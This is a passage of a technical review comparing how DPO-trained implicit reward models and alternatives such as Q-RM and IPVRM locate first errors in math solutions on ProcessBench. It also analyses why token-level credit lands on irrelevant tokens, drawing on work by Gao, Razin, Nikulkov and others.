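Gao and colleagues compared the DPO-RM with the implicit PRM, Q-RM (the explicit model from the line-break comparison), EndoRM and their own method, IPVRM (implicit prefix-value reward model). EndoRM takes its token rewards from the tuned model itself, without learning from the pairs. IPVRM is a log ratio whose training loss applies after every token instead of once per solution.

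| Average first-error F1 | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-RM | 27.8 | 42.4 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
| Implicit PRM | 25.4 | 42.2 | 27.9 | 30.0 |
| EndoRM | 30.6 | 30.8 | 30.2 | 28.8 |
| Q-RM | 38.2 | 45.3 | 27.3 | 37.7 |
| IPVRM | 39.1 | 45.6 | 34.0 | 38.3 |

If a model correctly reports no error in half of the error-free solutions, an F1 of 27.8 means that it names the right step in about 19% of the flawed ones, and an F1 of 42.4 means about 37%. The actual accuracies on the two kinds of solution are unknown because Gao and colleagues report only the F1, and a DPO-RM that flags errors too often could get the same score as one that flags them too rarely.

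A method that ignores the text could match some of the lower scores. Suppose a quarter of all first errors were in step 2, and a scorer flagged step 2 in two-thirds of solutions, chosen at random. It would be right on a third of the error-free solutions and a sixth of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 22. The DPO-RMs on the two Llama models and the small Qwen model scored between 21.2 and 27.4 on the two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, so they may have found very little on those problems.

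### A good ranker can be a poor locator

The DPO-RM was almost as good as Q-RM at choosing the best of 4, 16 or 64 sampled solutions to a problem, with average accuracy within a point of Q-RM's on all four base models. But on ProcessBench it trailed Q-RM by 10.4 points with Qwen3-0.6B and 5.8 with Llama-3.2-3B.

A reward can rank solutions well and still be bad at finding the first error. Suppose training spreads the reward evenly, so that every token in a correct solution scores slightly above zero and every token in a flawed one slightly below. This model would rank every pair correctly. On ProcessBench, with a threshold of 0.5, it would flag nothing in the correct solutions and step 1 in all the flawed ones, so it would be right about a flawed solution only when the first error was in step 1. If 15% of the flawed solutions had their first error there, the model's F1 would be 26, close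 to the DPO-RM's score with the smallest models.

The DPO-RM probably isn't doing exactly this, but the published numbers don't rule out something similar. A direct test would compare the average score of the wrong step in flawed solutions with the average score of the steps before it, but Gao and colleagues don't report this comparison.

With Qwen3-8B, the DPO-RM was only 2.9 points behind Q-RM and beat it on the MATH problems, 48.2 to 45.2. This is weak evidence that larger models divide the credit better, because Qwen3-8B is the only large model in the test and the results for the two Llama models don't support that conclusion. The two methods were level with Llama-3.2-1B, but Q-RM was ahead with Llama-3.2-3B, where its score was 10.4 points higher and the DPO-RM's only 4.4 points higher. Llama-3.2-1B may be a special case, because it solved only about 11% of MATH-500 after tuning and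 may have been too weak for either method to learn much from its solutions.

The DPO-RM's rewards did harm in training on the same two models where it was much worse than Q-RM at locating errors. Gao and colleagues trained the tuned models further by reinforcement learning, using each reward model's token scores together with the checked final answer. Compared with using the final answer alone, adding the DPO-RM's scores lowered average accuracy on five math tests from 14.5% to 14.0% with Qwen3-0.6B and from 9.8% to 8.8% with Llama-3.2-3B. It raised accuracy by 0.8 points with Qwen3-8B and 0.3 points with Llama-3.2-1B. These differences are small and there are only four models, so this pattern could be a coincidence.

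### A score that never saw the pairs

EndoRM beat the DPO-RM by nearly three points with both Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B. EndoRM had no access to the preference pairs, so this result casts some doubt on the idea that the pairs teach a model where errors are.

Most of EndoRM's lead came from Omni-MATH, the hardest set. EndoRM scored 31.5 there with Qwen3-0.6B and 32.0 with Llama-3.2-1B, while the DPO-RM scored 22.9 and 22.0. On GSM8K, the grade-school set, the DPO-RM was about even with EndoRM for the Qwen model and five points ahead for the Llama model. The small models may therefore have learned something from the preference pairs about errors in easy problems that didn't carry over to hard ones.

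EndoRM was also the worst of the five at choosing among sampled solutions, on all four base models. Its ProcessBench average stayed between 28.8 and 30.8 across base models, even though the tuned models' accuracy on MATH-500 ranged from 11% to 61%. The score therefore probably depends on something other than whether the math is right. That makes it a useful minimum for comparison, and the DPO-RM beats it convincingly only with Qwen3-8B, by 11.6 points.

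### One step or the whole solution so far

Yuan and colleagues' evaluation code uses the whole-prefix score. Gao and colleagues compared it with their own step-only score on Qwen3-0.6B.

| Average first-error F1, Qwen3-0.6B | Whole prefix | Step only |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-RM | 23.2 | 27.8 |
| Implicit PRM | 23.8 | 25.4 |
| IPVRM | 32.1 | 39.1 |

For the DPO-RM, the step-only score was higher on all four problem sets, by 3.7 to 5.3 points. This fits the theory, since rewards from earlier steps can hide a drop in the whole-prefix score.

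The gain required no retraining and is almost half the size of the gap by which the DPO-RM trails Q-RM on this model. The implicit PRM scored slightly higher than the DPO-RM under the prefix rule but lower under the step rule, so differences of one or two points between log-ratio models mean little unless the scoring rule is the same. Gao and colleagues published this comparison only for their smallest Qwen model.

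### Tagged solutions and plain ones

The sampled solutions in the ranking test had the same tags as the training pairs, but the ProcessBench solutions have no tags. Gao and colleagues call this a format shift and conclude that the DPO-RM and the implicit PRM learn structural patterns from the training solutions, and that these patterns don't transfer.

The mechanism is plausible. The reference model learned to write under tags, so it may assign high probability to a tag at the start of a step. DPO trained the model only on tagged text, so it did not control the log ratio between the two models on untagged paragraphs. If the models assign different probabilities to a tag at the start of an untagged step, that difference affects the step's reward whether or not the math is right.

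Gao and colleagues could have separated the effect of the format from that of the task by having people mark the first errors in the tuned model's own tagged solutions, or by training on plain solutions and scoring ProcessBench again.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the second experiment in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. They trained implicit PRMs with β = 0.05 on 445,000 solutions, labeled correct or incorrect, from the Math-Shepherd dataset, which doesn't use those tags. Their implicit PRM based on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 30.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 30.0 for Gao and colleagues' implicit PRM based on Llama-3.2-3B. If the tags were the main obstacle, we would expect a larger difference. The comparison isn't clean, because Jia and colleagues used an instruction-tuned base model and chose the threshold that did best on the MATH portion of the benchmark,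 but both choices should have raised their score.

Jia and colleagues inserted a double line break after every step for their other reward models and read the score there. They left the text unchanged for the implicit PRM because its reward comes from a log ratio of probabilities, which an extra token would change.

The design also favours IPVRM in how the settings were chosen. Gao and colleagues tried three settings of IPVRM's margin and measured each on ProcessBench, but they took the DPO-RM's β from Yuan and colleagues and report no search of their own. Three of the five researchers had also worked on Q-RM, the strongest competitor, so nobody in this comparison had a reason to get the most out of plain DPO. This doesn't make the DPO-RM's scores wrong, and the two Llama-3.2-3B results above agree well.

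### Training the reward at every token

IPVRM is interesting here mainly because it keeps the log ratio and changes the training. For each position $t$ in a solution, it takes the average log ratio of the tokens so far, multiplied by β:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi(y_i\mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

The loss pushes this average above +5 at every position if the solution ends in the right answer, and below −5 if it ends in a wrong one. Gao and colleagues set β to 10, so a value of 5 corresponds to an average log ratio of 0.5, which means the trained model makes tokens on average about 1.6 times as probable as the reference model does.

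The correct opening steps of a failed solution get the label "wrong", but over many solutions the labels partly balance out. If six of ten solutions with the same opening succeed, the opening's score is pushed up six times and down four times. If nine in ten of the solutions that go on to make a certain mistake fail, nearly all the pushes after the mistake are downward, so the score should fall at that point. With enough unfiltered samples and no margin, the score would estimate the chance of success from each position. Gao and colleagues used balanced pairs and a margin, so they treat the score as a way to tell good prefixes from bad ones, not as a probability. They acknowledge that solutions that make a mistake, recover and reach the right answer add noise.

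IPVRM beat the DPO-RM by 11.3 points with Qwen3-0.6B, about 6.5 with each of the Llama models and 3.2 with Qwen3-8B. IPVRM's margin explains only a little of this advantage, since the method still scored 37.0 with Qwen3-0.6B without it. So a log ratio can locate errors about as well as Q-RM's separate scoring network if training constrains it throughout the solution. Gao and colleagues likewise say they have no objection to the log ratio itself.

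They also varied how much weight each position gets. With Qwen3-0.6B, giving more weight to late positions raised accuracy at choosing among sampled MATH-500 solutions from 45.2% to 46.5% but lowered the ProcessBench score from 39.1 to 37.2. Giving more weight to early positions lowered accuracy to 43.1% and raised the ProcessBench score to 40.1. Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern on ProcessBench, although the early weighting made almost no difference to its ranking of solutions. This is better evidence of a trade-off between ranking solutions and locating errors than the comparison between methods, because only the weights changed.

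### Does a drop at one token predict failure?

The theory in the first section implies that a token's reward is the change it causes in the expected outcome. Gao and colleagues checked this for IPVRM with Qwen3-0.6B. They cut off the tuned model's MATH-500 solutions at random points, took the five most probable next tokens at each cut, and had the tuned model finish the solution once from each token. This gave 2,500 continuations, each with a right or wrong final answer.

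The change in value at the added token had a correlation of 0.02 with success, which is indistinguishable from zero with 2,500 samples. The value of the prefix, which is the sum of all token rewards up to that point, did better, with an AUROC of 0.64.

The near-zero correlation is less damaging than it sounds, because a single continuation is a very noisy measure. The tuned model solved about a third of these problems. If choosing one token over another typically changed the chance of success by five percentage points, and a reward tracked this change perfectly, its correlation with a single right-or-wrong outcome would still be only about 0.11. Many tokens change the chance by far less. Finishing each branch twenty or thirty times instead of once would have shown whether the token's reward was really related to success. The check neither supports nor refutes reading a single token's reward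 as a judgement.

Much of the AUROC of 0.64 could come from separating problems that the model was likely to solve from problems it wasn't, rather than good continuations from bad ones. The number of continuations suggests one cut in each of the 500 problems, so the five branches of a problem share almost all of their text and have similar values. Gao and colleagues also write the value between absolute-value bars. If they discarded its sign, a prefix that the model rated as hopeless would have counted as promising, but they may mean only that they used the value itself and not its change.

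This check covered only IPVRM, the best of the five at locating errors. There is no equivalent figure for the DPO-RM, whose training constrained its token rewards less.

### Two other groups' scores

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, reports that a DPO-trained log-ratio model based on Llama-3.1-8B averages 43.2 on ProcessBench, almost the same as Gao and colleagues' 42.4 with Qwen3-8B. The averages agree partly by accident, because Nikulkov's model scored higher on GSM8K (72.1 against 52.2) and lower on the three harder sets (46.0, 28.0 and 26.7 against 48.2, 36.0 and 33.3).

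Nikulkov chose the threshold and one of several methods for combining token scores into a step score to maximize F1 on GSM8K, which inflates that F1. The Llama model also had an advantage because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 526 of the 3,400 ProcessBench solutions, and Yuan and colleagues used the same model to write the training solutions for this kind of reward.

Another of Nikulkov's results casts doubt on where the signal comes from. Without a reference model, the DPO model averaged 42.8, and on the two olympiad-level sets it scored 34.1 and 36.7, well above the full log ratio's 28.0 and 26.7. The implicit token reward is supposed to measure what training changed, which requires comparison with the reference model. If omitting that comparison does not lower the average, some of the model's success may have a simpler source, such as models' tendency to assign low probability to wrong steps.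 Yuan and colleagues also found that dropping the reference model did no harm when they chose among sampled solutions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without any reward training already judged solutions fairly well, with an average accuracy of 45.8% against 50.4% for the DPO version.

Nikulkov also measured how early the log ratio becomes informative, using general preference data instead of math. For seven base models, summing the DPO rewards over the first half of each response identified the preferred response 74% to 80% of the time. Explicit reward models scored 48% to 60% at the same point, because they are trained only at the last token. On full responses the explicit models were more accurate, usually by six to eleven points. The partial sums of a DPO reward therefore carry information about quality before the response ends, which gives the theory some support, although half a response is a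 much larger unit than a step.

Nikulkov's own method trains an explicit reward model so that its output at every token predicts the final score. It reached 44.9, 1.7 points above the DPO model. IPVRM's lead over the DPO-RM at a similar size was 3.2 points. Both methods supervise the middle of the text as well as the end, which helps little at 8 billion parameters.

Jia and colleagues' implicit PRM scored 30.9 with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 32.5 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model built for math. The second score is ten points below the scores with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Evidently, a larger model isn't enough to locate errors well, and the training data or the choice of threshold may matter as much as size.

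Jia and colleagues attribute the problem to summing step scores. Because a log-ratio model does this, the training loss penalizes every step of a failed solution equally, including the sound ones before the error. They instead treat a solution as only as good as its weakest step. Their method estimates the chance that an error has occurred by each step, then combines these estimates into one score for the solution, giving more weight to the steps that look worst. Trained on final answers alone, it scored 37.6 and 40.2 on the two base models. They had first tried the strictest version, which scores a solution by its worst step alone, but that model made meaningful predictions only at the end of each solution and gave the same trivial value everywhere else.

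### What step labels add

Scores fall steeply from easy problems to hard ones in all of these studies. Jia and colleagues' 3B implicit PRM scored 54.8 on GSM8K but only 12.4 on Omni-MATH. Training on final answers could explain part of this drop, because many flawed solutions to hard problems still reach the right answer. But a model that missed the error in all 259 such Omni-MATH solutions and got everything else right would have an F1 of 79, so missing these errors can't account for scores in the teens and twenties.

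Zheng and colleagues scored several process reward models trained with step labels. Those whose labels were generated automatically from sampled continuations averaged between 26.6 and 31.5. A 7-billion-parameter model they trained on PRM800K, a large set of human judgements of individual steps, reached 56.5. A DPO-RM of similar size scored between the models with automatic labels and the PRM800K model. Jia and colleagues' results suggest that the advantage over automatic labels is real, since they trained both kinds of model on the same solutions and base models. Their implicit PRM beat the model with automatic step labels by 9.1 points on the smaller base model and 4.7 on the larger one.

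| Model | What it learned from | Average F1 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Step labels | 73.5 | Nikulkov |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human step labels | 56.5 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Nikulkov's explicit model, Llama-3.1-8B | Whole solutions | 44.9 | Nikulkov |
| DPO log ratio, Llama-3.1-8B | Whole solutions | 43.2 | Nikulkov |
| DPO-RM, Qwen3-8B | Whole solutions | 42.4 | Gao and colleagues |
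| Skywork-PRM-7B | Step labels | 42.1 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Implicit PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Whole solutions | 32.5 | Jia and colleagues |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Automatic step labels | 31.5 | Zheng and colleagues |

These rows differ in base model and training set, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to the labels. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same base model throughout. They trained Qwen3-4B to estimate, at each step, the chance that the step breaks sound reasoning and the chance that it repairs an earlier mistake. From these they calculated the probability that the reasoning so far is valid. They did this training with step labels, with whole-solution labels, and with both.

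| Training labels | First-error F1 on ProcessBench | Accuracy at choosing among sampled solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole solutions only | 56.2 | 74.2% |
| Steps only | 58.3 | 72.0% |
| Both | 65.8 | 74.4% |

Step labels added 9.6 points to the ProcessBench score but barely improved the ranking of solutions. Whole-solution labels give a model nearly all it needs to pick good solutions, but they leave out much of what it needs to find the mistake.

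The score of 56.2 is about 13 points higher than any DPO score above, and it came from a model with half as many parameters and no step labels. Whole-solution labels must therefore contain more information about where errors are than a DPO-trained log ratio extracts from them. Part of the difference may be label quality, because Gan and colleagues used a dataset from which a language model had filtered out doubtful cases, such as right answers reached by bad reasoning. They also found that the score of the model trained on both whole-solution and step labels fell from 65.8 to 61.8 when the whole-solution labels could influence only the final step.

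This helps to explain an earlier result that seems to point the other way. Yuan and colleagues gave their DPO-trained model a second round of training on automatic step labels, raising the reward of steps labelled good and lowering that of steps labelled bad. This didn't improve the model's average accuracy at choosing among sampled solutions, which was 50.4% before and 50.1% after. They took this as further evidence that a strong process reward model doesn't need step labels, but added that their labels were noisy and that a better training method might have made use of them.

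But Yuan and colleagues measured only ranking, and Gan and colleagues' step labels made no real difference to ranking either. Yuan and colleagues didn't score their models on ProcessBench, which came out in the same month as their paper, so their experiment doesn't show whether the step labels made the DPO model better at finding the wrong step.

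## Why does credit land on irrelevant tokens?

The DPO loss depends on a response's token rewards only through their sum, so credit may land on irrelevant tokens because training rarely requires it to land on particular ones. Researchers have also blamed the log ratio's sensitivity to wording, a conflict between writing responses and judging them, and preference data in which the first few words are enough to identify the preferred response.

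### Many divisions of credit fit the same pair

Suppose the prompt is "What is 12 − 4?", the preferred response is "It equals 8" and the rejected one is "That makes 7". Let each word be one token, let β be 1, and let the reference model give each of the six words a probability of 0.3 where it appears. DPO training could produce any of these token rewards:

| Where the credit falls | It | equals | 8 | That | makes | 7 |
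|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the numbers | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| On the opening words | +0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Evenly | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| On the opening words, with the numbers reversed | +1.0 | 0 | −0.4 | −1.0 | 0 | +0.4 |

In every row, the rewards add up to +0.6 for the preferred response and −0.6 for the rejected one. Every row therefore gives the same 77% probability that a judge will choose the preferred response, and the same loss of 0.26. Every row also describes a possible language model. In the last row, for example, training raises the probability of "It" from 0.3 to 0.82, lowers the probability of "That" to 0.11 and raises the probability of the wrong answer, "7", to 0.45.

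Only the first row gives the mistake the lowest reward. The last row gives the wrong number a positive reward, as plain DPO did in two of the Chatbot Arena examples, and nothing in this pair penalizes that assignment.

The training steps don't favour the first row either. The loss pushes the log probabilities of "It", "equals" and "8" up and those of "That", "makes" and "7" down, all with equal force. Differences between tokens can come only from how easily each probability moves and from what the model learns from other pairs about similar text.

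Another pair can limit which tokens get the credit. If judges also prefer "It equals 8" to "It equals 7", the rewards for the two shared words cancel, so the model has to give "8" a higher reward than "7". This would explain why training pairs with shared beginnings gave better token rewards in the math and translation studies.

### What complete data would settle

With unlimited comparisons, we would know how often judges prefer one response to another for every pair of possible responses to a prompt, and the ambiguity in the table would disappear. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those frequencies give the difference in reward between any two responses, and a perfectly fitted DPO model has to match all of the differences. Because the probabilities of all the responses must also add up to 1, only one probability is possible for each response. These determine the probability of each token,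 which is the total probability of all responses that begin with the text so far plus that token, divided by the total for all responses that begin with the text so far.

Real datasets are far from complete. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 300-token responses has about 1,400 digits, and Gao and colleagues formed only one pair of responses per prompt. The misplaced credit is therefore partly due to finite data and not only to the loss.

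Rafailov and colleagues showed that many token-level rewards lead to the same optimal model, so even complete data would not reveal the reward that the judge attached to each token. For example, one judge might award a point as soon as "8" appears, and another might award it at the end of any response that contains "8".

This remaining ambiguity matters less for finding errors, because with complete data the log ratio would still drop where the expected outcome dropped, even if we couldn't tell when the judge applied the penalty. The practical problem is how a network divides credit among tokens when its training pairs don't determine the division.

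### Rewards that follow the wording

Razin and colleagues studied how a training step on one pair changes the reward of a response outside the training data. To make the mathematics tractable, they updated only the network's last layer and held fixed its hidden representations, the lists of numbers it computes from the text so far.

With an explicit reward model, a new response gains reward if its representation is closer to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's. Its wording affects the reward only through this representation, so two responses with similar meanings usually gain or lose reward together.

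For an implicit reward model, the change is a sum over all pairings of a token $a$ in the new response with a token $b$ in a training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two contexts by the coefficient

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - P_b(a) - P_a(b) + \sum_v P_a(v)\,P_b(v),$$

where $P_a$ and $P_b$ are the model's probabilities for the next token at the two positions, and $\mathbb{1}[a=b]$ is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Terms from the preferred response count positively, and terms from the rejected one count negatively.

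Suppose the model gives "yes" and "sure" a probability of 0.5 each in both contexts. If the preferred response contains "yes", the coefficient is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +0.5 for another "yes" and −0.5 for "sure". The step raises the reward of one word and lowers the reward of its synonym by the same amount, because any probability one word gains at a position must come from the other.

The formula may also explain why calculated results often get little credit. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.99 and one alternative 0.01, the coefficient for the same token in the same context is 0.0002, compared with 0.5 in the example above. A number after an equals sign often has a probability near 1, so a training step barely changes its reward. A line break is less predictable because the text could continue in other ways, so its reward changes more easily. It is also the same token in every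 response, so small changes from many pairs can add up.

That could produce the large rewards for line breaks in the Q-RM comparison, if the correct solutions in its training data tended to have more line breaks. They may have, because nine models of different ability wrote the solutions, and the stronger ones may have formatted theirs differently. Counting the line breaks in the correct and incorrect solutions would test this.

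#### Paraphrases and translations

Razin and colleagues first tested their prediction on short answers to prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. In training, the preferred answers agreed ("A truthful reply is yes") and the rejected ones disagreed ("My judgement: no"). The test used new wordings, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". Explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while implicit models were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. This fits the formula, since raising the probability of "yes" can lower that of "certainly", and lowering the probability of "no" can raise that of "nope".

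They then trained both kinds of reward model on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, starting from six Gemma, Qwen and Llama language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the test responses, and one of the 40 paraphrases checked had changed the meaning. The table shows how often each kind of reward model preferred the better response, averaged over the six starting models.

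| Test pairs | Explicit reward models | Implicit reward models |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Math pairs from RewardBench | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Math pairs from RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Code pairs from RewardBench | 75.4% | 83.0% |

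The implicit models did worse on every version of the chat responses, but not when the subject changed to math or code. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models depend more on superficial wording.

The chat results support this less clearly than the short-answer test. Paraphrasing the responses lowered performance by 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit ones, and translation hurt the explicit models more. The implicit models already performed worse on the original responses. Razin and colleagues attribute that gap to wording too, since those responses also express familiar kinds of content in new words. This is plausible, but other weaknesses could produce the same gap.

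The contrast is sharper in their math experiment. After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, the explicit and implicit models both ranked about 97% of new RewardMATH pairs correctly. On RewardBench's math pairs, the explicit models reached 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%, which is close to guessing. The two datasets may differ in more than wording, but evidently only the explicit models learned something that carried over.

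#### Earlier evidence

Lin and colleagues had already found that DPO-RMs lose more accuracy than explicit reward models on unfamiliar data. Across three base models, three training sets and three random seeds, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons on data like the training data and in more than 90% on data from other sources.

They also varied one thing at a time. In one experiment, a different language model wrote the responses to the same prompts. In the other, the models trained on summaries of Reddit posts and ranked summaries of news articles. The DPO-RM did worse in both. The first result fits the explanation based on wording, because a different model phrases its responses differently. The second seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' finding that implicit models still work when the topic changes, though moving from Reddit to news also changes the vocabulary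 and style.

All this evidence is about ranking whole responses, and Razin and colleagues leave rewards for intermediate steps to future work. But a response's total reward is the sum of its token rewards, so if rewording the response changes the total without changing the meaning, some token rewards must depend on the wording. A correct step in unfamiliar words could then score lower than a wrong step in familiar ones. The ranking tests can't show how often this happens or whether the reward would still drop noticeably at a real error.

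### Can one model both write and judge?

*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, the paper that introduced Q-RM, attributes the misplaced credit to the DPO-RM also being a text generator. It argues that a model can assign a high probability to a wrong token, so a high probability doesn't imply a high reward. Q-RM's scores, by contrast, don't have to form a probability distribution.

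Confidence alone can't explain a high DPO reward, because a token gets a positive reward only if training made it more probable.

Using probabilities as scores limits how large a positive reward a token can get. A probability can't exceed 1, so a token that the reference model already gives 0.9 can't have a log ratio above 0.11, however much a judge likes it. This may be harmless for finding errors, since a nearly certain token changes expectations very little. Negative rewards have no equivalent limit.

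Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit model can learn to recognize good answers without becoming much better at producing them. This counters a stronger version of the argument, which holds that implicit models judge badly because they must learn to do both. An implicit model can score every correct response at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one while its chance of producing a correct response grows by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that factor is about 2.7. If the reference model answers correctly once in a million attempts, a model with perfect judgement might do so fewer than three times in a million.

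Their experiment used the task of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Checking such a route is much easier than finding one. Each prompt described a network of ten points. Both responses listed the points in some order, but only the preferred response's order formed a Hamiltonian cycle. They trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks and tested them on 200 new ones.

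The implicit models ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit ones. But when Razin and colleagues asked the implicit models to write a cycle for each network, they didn't produce a single correct one, even for the training networks. So a model can rank answers to a task accurately without being able to do the task itself.

This shows that a log-ratio model can learn to judge answers without first learning to write good ones. It doesn't test whether the credit falls in the right place, but the task is well suited to such a test. A program could find the exact point where each rejected route can no longer become a cycle, and a researcher could check whether the token reward drops there.

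Yuan and colleagues found evidence of a different trade-off. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four losses that use the log ratio as the reward, then measured how well each model chose among sampled math solutions and how well it solved problems itself.

| Training loss | Average accuracy when choosing solutions | Accuracy when solving MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 45.8% | 45.2% |
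| DPO | 50.4% | 25.8% |
| NCA, another loss that uses pairs | 49.4% | 35.6% |
| Cross-entropy on correct/incorrect labels | 48.4% | 28.6% |
| KTO, a loss that uses single labelled responses | 45.7% | 46.6% |

The three models that became better judges became much worse at solving problems, while the KTO model became better at solving problems but not at judging. Learning to judge does seem to have damaged the models' ability to write solutions, but a DPO-RM doesn't need to write them. The table could still support the Q-RM argument if the KTO model failed to improve as a judge because it kept that ability, but the four losses differ in too many ways to tell.

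The Q-RM researchers also suspect that dividing by a reference model produces extreme rewards. This can happen with rare tokens, because a rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 has the same log ratio as a rise from 0.05 to 0.5 but changes the model's output far less. However, line breaks, their main example, are not rare. When Razin and colleagues removed the reference model from one of their implicit reward models, it was still less accurate than the explicit reward model on reworded responses.

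### Credit gathered at the start of a response

Some of the imbalance may come from the preference data. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut off the ends of the responses in preference datasets and used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on what remained. They then measured the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length.

| Part of each response used for training | Adjusted win rate |
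|---|---|
| All | 24.9% |
| First 50% | 25.2% |
| First 40% | 24.9% |
| First 33% | 23.5% |
| First 25% | 21.1% |
| No DPO training | 21.5% |

The second half of each response added no measurable benefit. The result was similar for explicit reward models on one of the datasets, where they reached 75.9% accuracy on RewardBench after training on full responses and 76.4% after training on only the first 40% of each response.

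Qi and colleagues then had an existing DPO-trained model answer 1,000 instructions and measured the KL divergence between it and its starting model at each position. The KL divergence is the log ratio of the two models' token probabilities, averaged over the tokens the trained model might choose. Multiplied by β, it is the average implicit token reward at that position on the trained model's own text. The divergence was highest in the first tokens and fell steeply as the response went on.

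Large rewards at the start of a response may be in the right place. In the paper's example, the question is whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, and both responses name a number in the first sentence. According to the theory, the reward should move there, because the rest of each response only defends the answer. An average over 1,000 varied instructions can't distinguish openings that decide the answer from openings that merely sound like a preferred response.

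The second kind would mislead error detection, especially on text that the DPO model didn't write. Suppose training made the model more likely to open with "To solve this" and less likely to open with "Sure". A correct solution that opens with "Sure" would then get a large negative reward on its first token, and a detector that looks for the lowest reward would flag that token. A mistake near the end of a solution, where the two models hardly differ, would lower the reward only slightly.

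Chat data may be an extreme case. Math solutions usually put the answer last, so later tokens have more influence on which response wins. But if the openings already predict which solution is correct, DPO's loss can fall without any change in how the model scores the later steps. Reward models that Qi and colleagues trained on shortened responses were sometimes better at ranking RewardBench's reasoning pairs. With one dataset, training on only the first 40% of each response raised accuracy on those pairs from 70.4% to 81.0%. With UltraFeedback, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 66.8%.

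### Which explanations fit the remedies

The four explanations lead to different expectations about what would improve the token rewards.

| Proposed cause | More training data | A larger model | A training signal at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss constrains only the total | Should help, especially with several responses per prompt | No clear prediction | Should help |
| Rewards follow the wording | Should help if the new data express the same content in different words | Should help little | Should help little |
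| Writing and judging conflict | Should help if it makes the model a better writer | Should help | Should not help, because one model still does both |
| Signals gather in early tokens | Should not help if the new data have the same imbalance | No clear prediction | Should help with later errors |

The prediction that larger models would do little about wording comes from another proof by Razin and colleagues. When representations are fixed and responses are one token long, an implicit model ranks pairs of unseen tokens at exactly chance, however good its representations are, because each token has its own weights in the last layer and training on other tokens never changes them. Full training changes the representations, so a larger model could still help in practice.

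The clearest result is that supervising every prefix improved the ProcessBench scores of all four base models that Gao and colleagues tested, while the reward remained a log ratio between two language models. This supports the explanation based on totals and counts against the one based on a conflict between writing and judging. It is also compatible with a problem in early tokens, because the new loss applies to both early and late positions.

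Model size is less informative. A larger model did much better in the Qwen family but only somewhat better in the Llama family, and either pattern could fit several of the explanations.

The best evidence on the amount of data again comes from ranking. Yuan and colleagues trained DPO models on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their math problems, and separately on two, four or eight sampled solutions per problem. More of either generally helped the models choose among solutions, and extra solutions helped more than extra problems. The explanation based on totals predicts this, because extra solutions to one problem add comparisons between ways of continuing from the same prompt. With only two solutions per problem, though, both were often right or both wrong, so many problems gave no pair, which could account for some of the gain from extra solutions.

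Training on more varied solutions didn't help. When Yuan and colleagues replaced half of the training solutions with ones from a less heavily trained version of the same model, average accuracy slipped from 50.4% to 49.9%. This is only weak evidence that wording isn't the main obstacle. Llama models wrote the training solutions and two of the three sets of test solutions, so handling unfamiliar wording better could have raised accuracy only a little.

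## What can make these comparisons misleading?

Where researchers set the zero point for rewards, which words they change, what annotators mark and when training stops can decide the result of a token-reward test, even though these choices have nothing to do with the model's ability to find errors. Most of the resulting faults are easy to fix.

### Zero is not neutral

A DPO reward tends to fall below zero on ordinary text. Rafailov and colleagues worked out the average reward of the next token when the reference model chooses it:

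$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

The KL divergence on the right is positive unless the two models assign the same probabilities, so any change from training makes the average reward on the reference model's text negative. In the Canberra example, the rewards of +0.38 and −0.62 average −0.12 on that text. The trained model picks "Canberra" 73% of the time, so the average on its own text is +0.11. When a third model wrote the text, as with most ProcessBench solutions, the average can have either sign.

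Rewards also depend on how the reference model was prepared. When Rafailov and colleagues tuned it on Reddit summaries before DPO, the rewards of both preferred and rejected summaries fell during training, while the gap between them widened. Without that tuning, the average reward showed no clear trend, and the rewards of preferred summaries stayed above zero.

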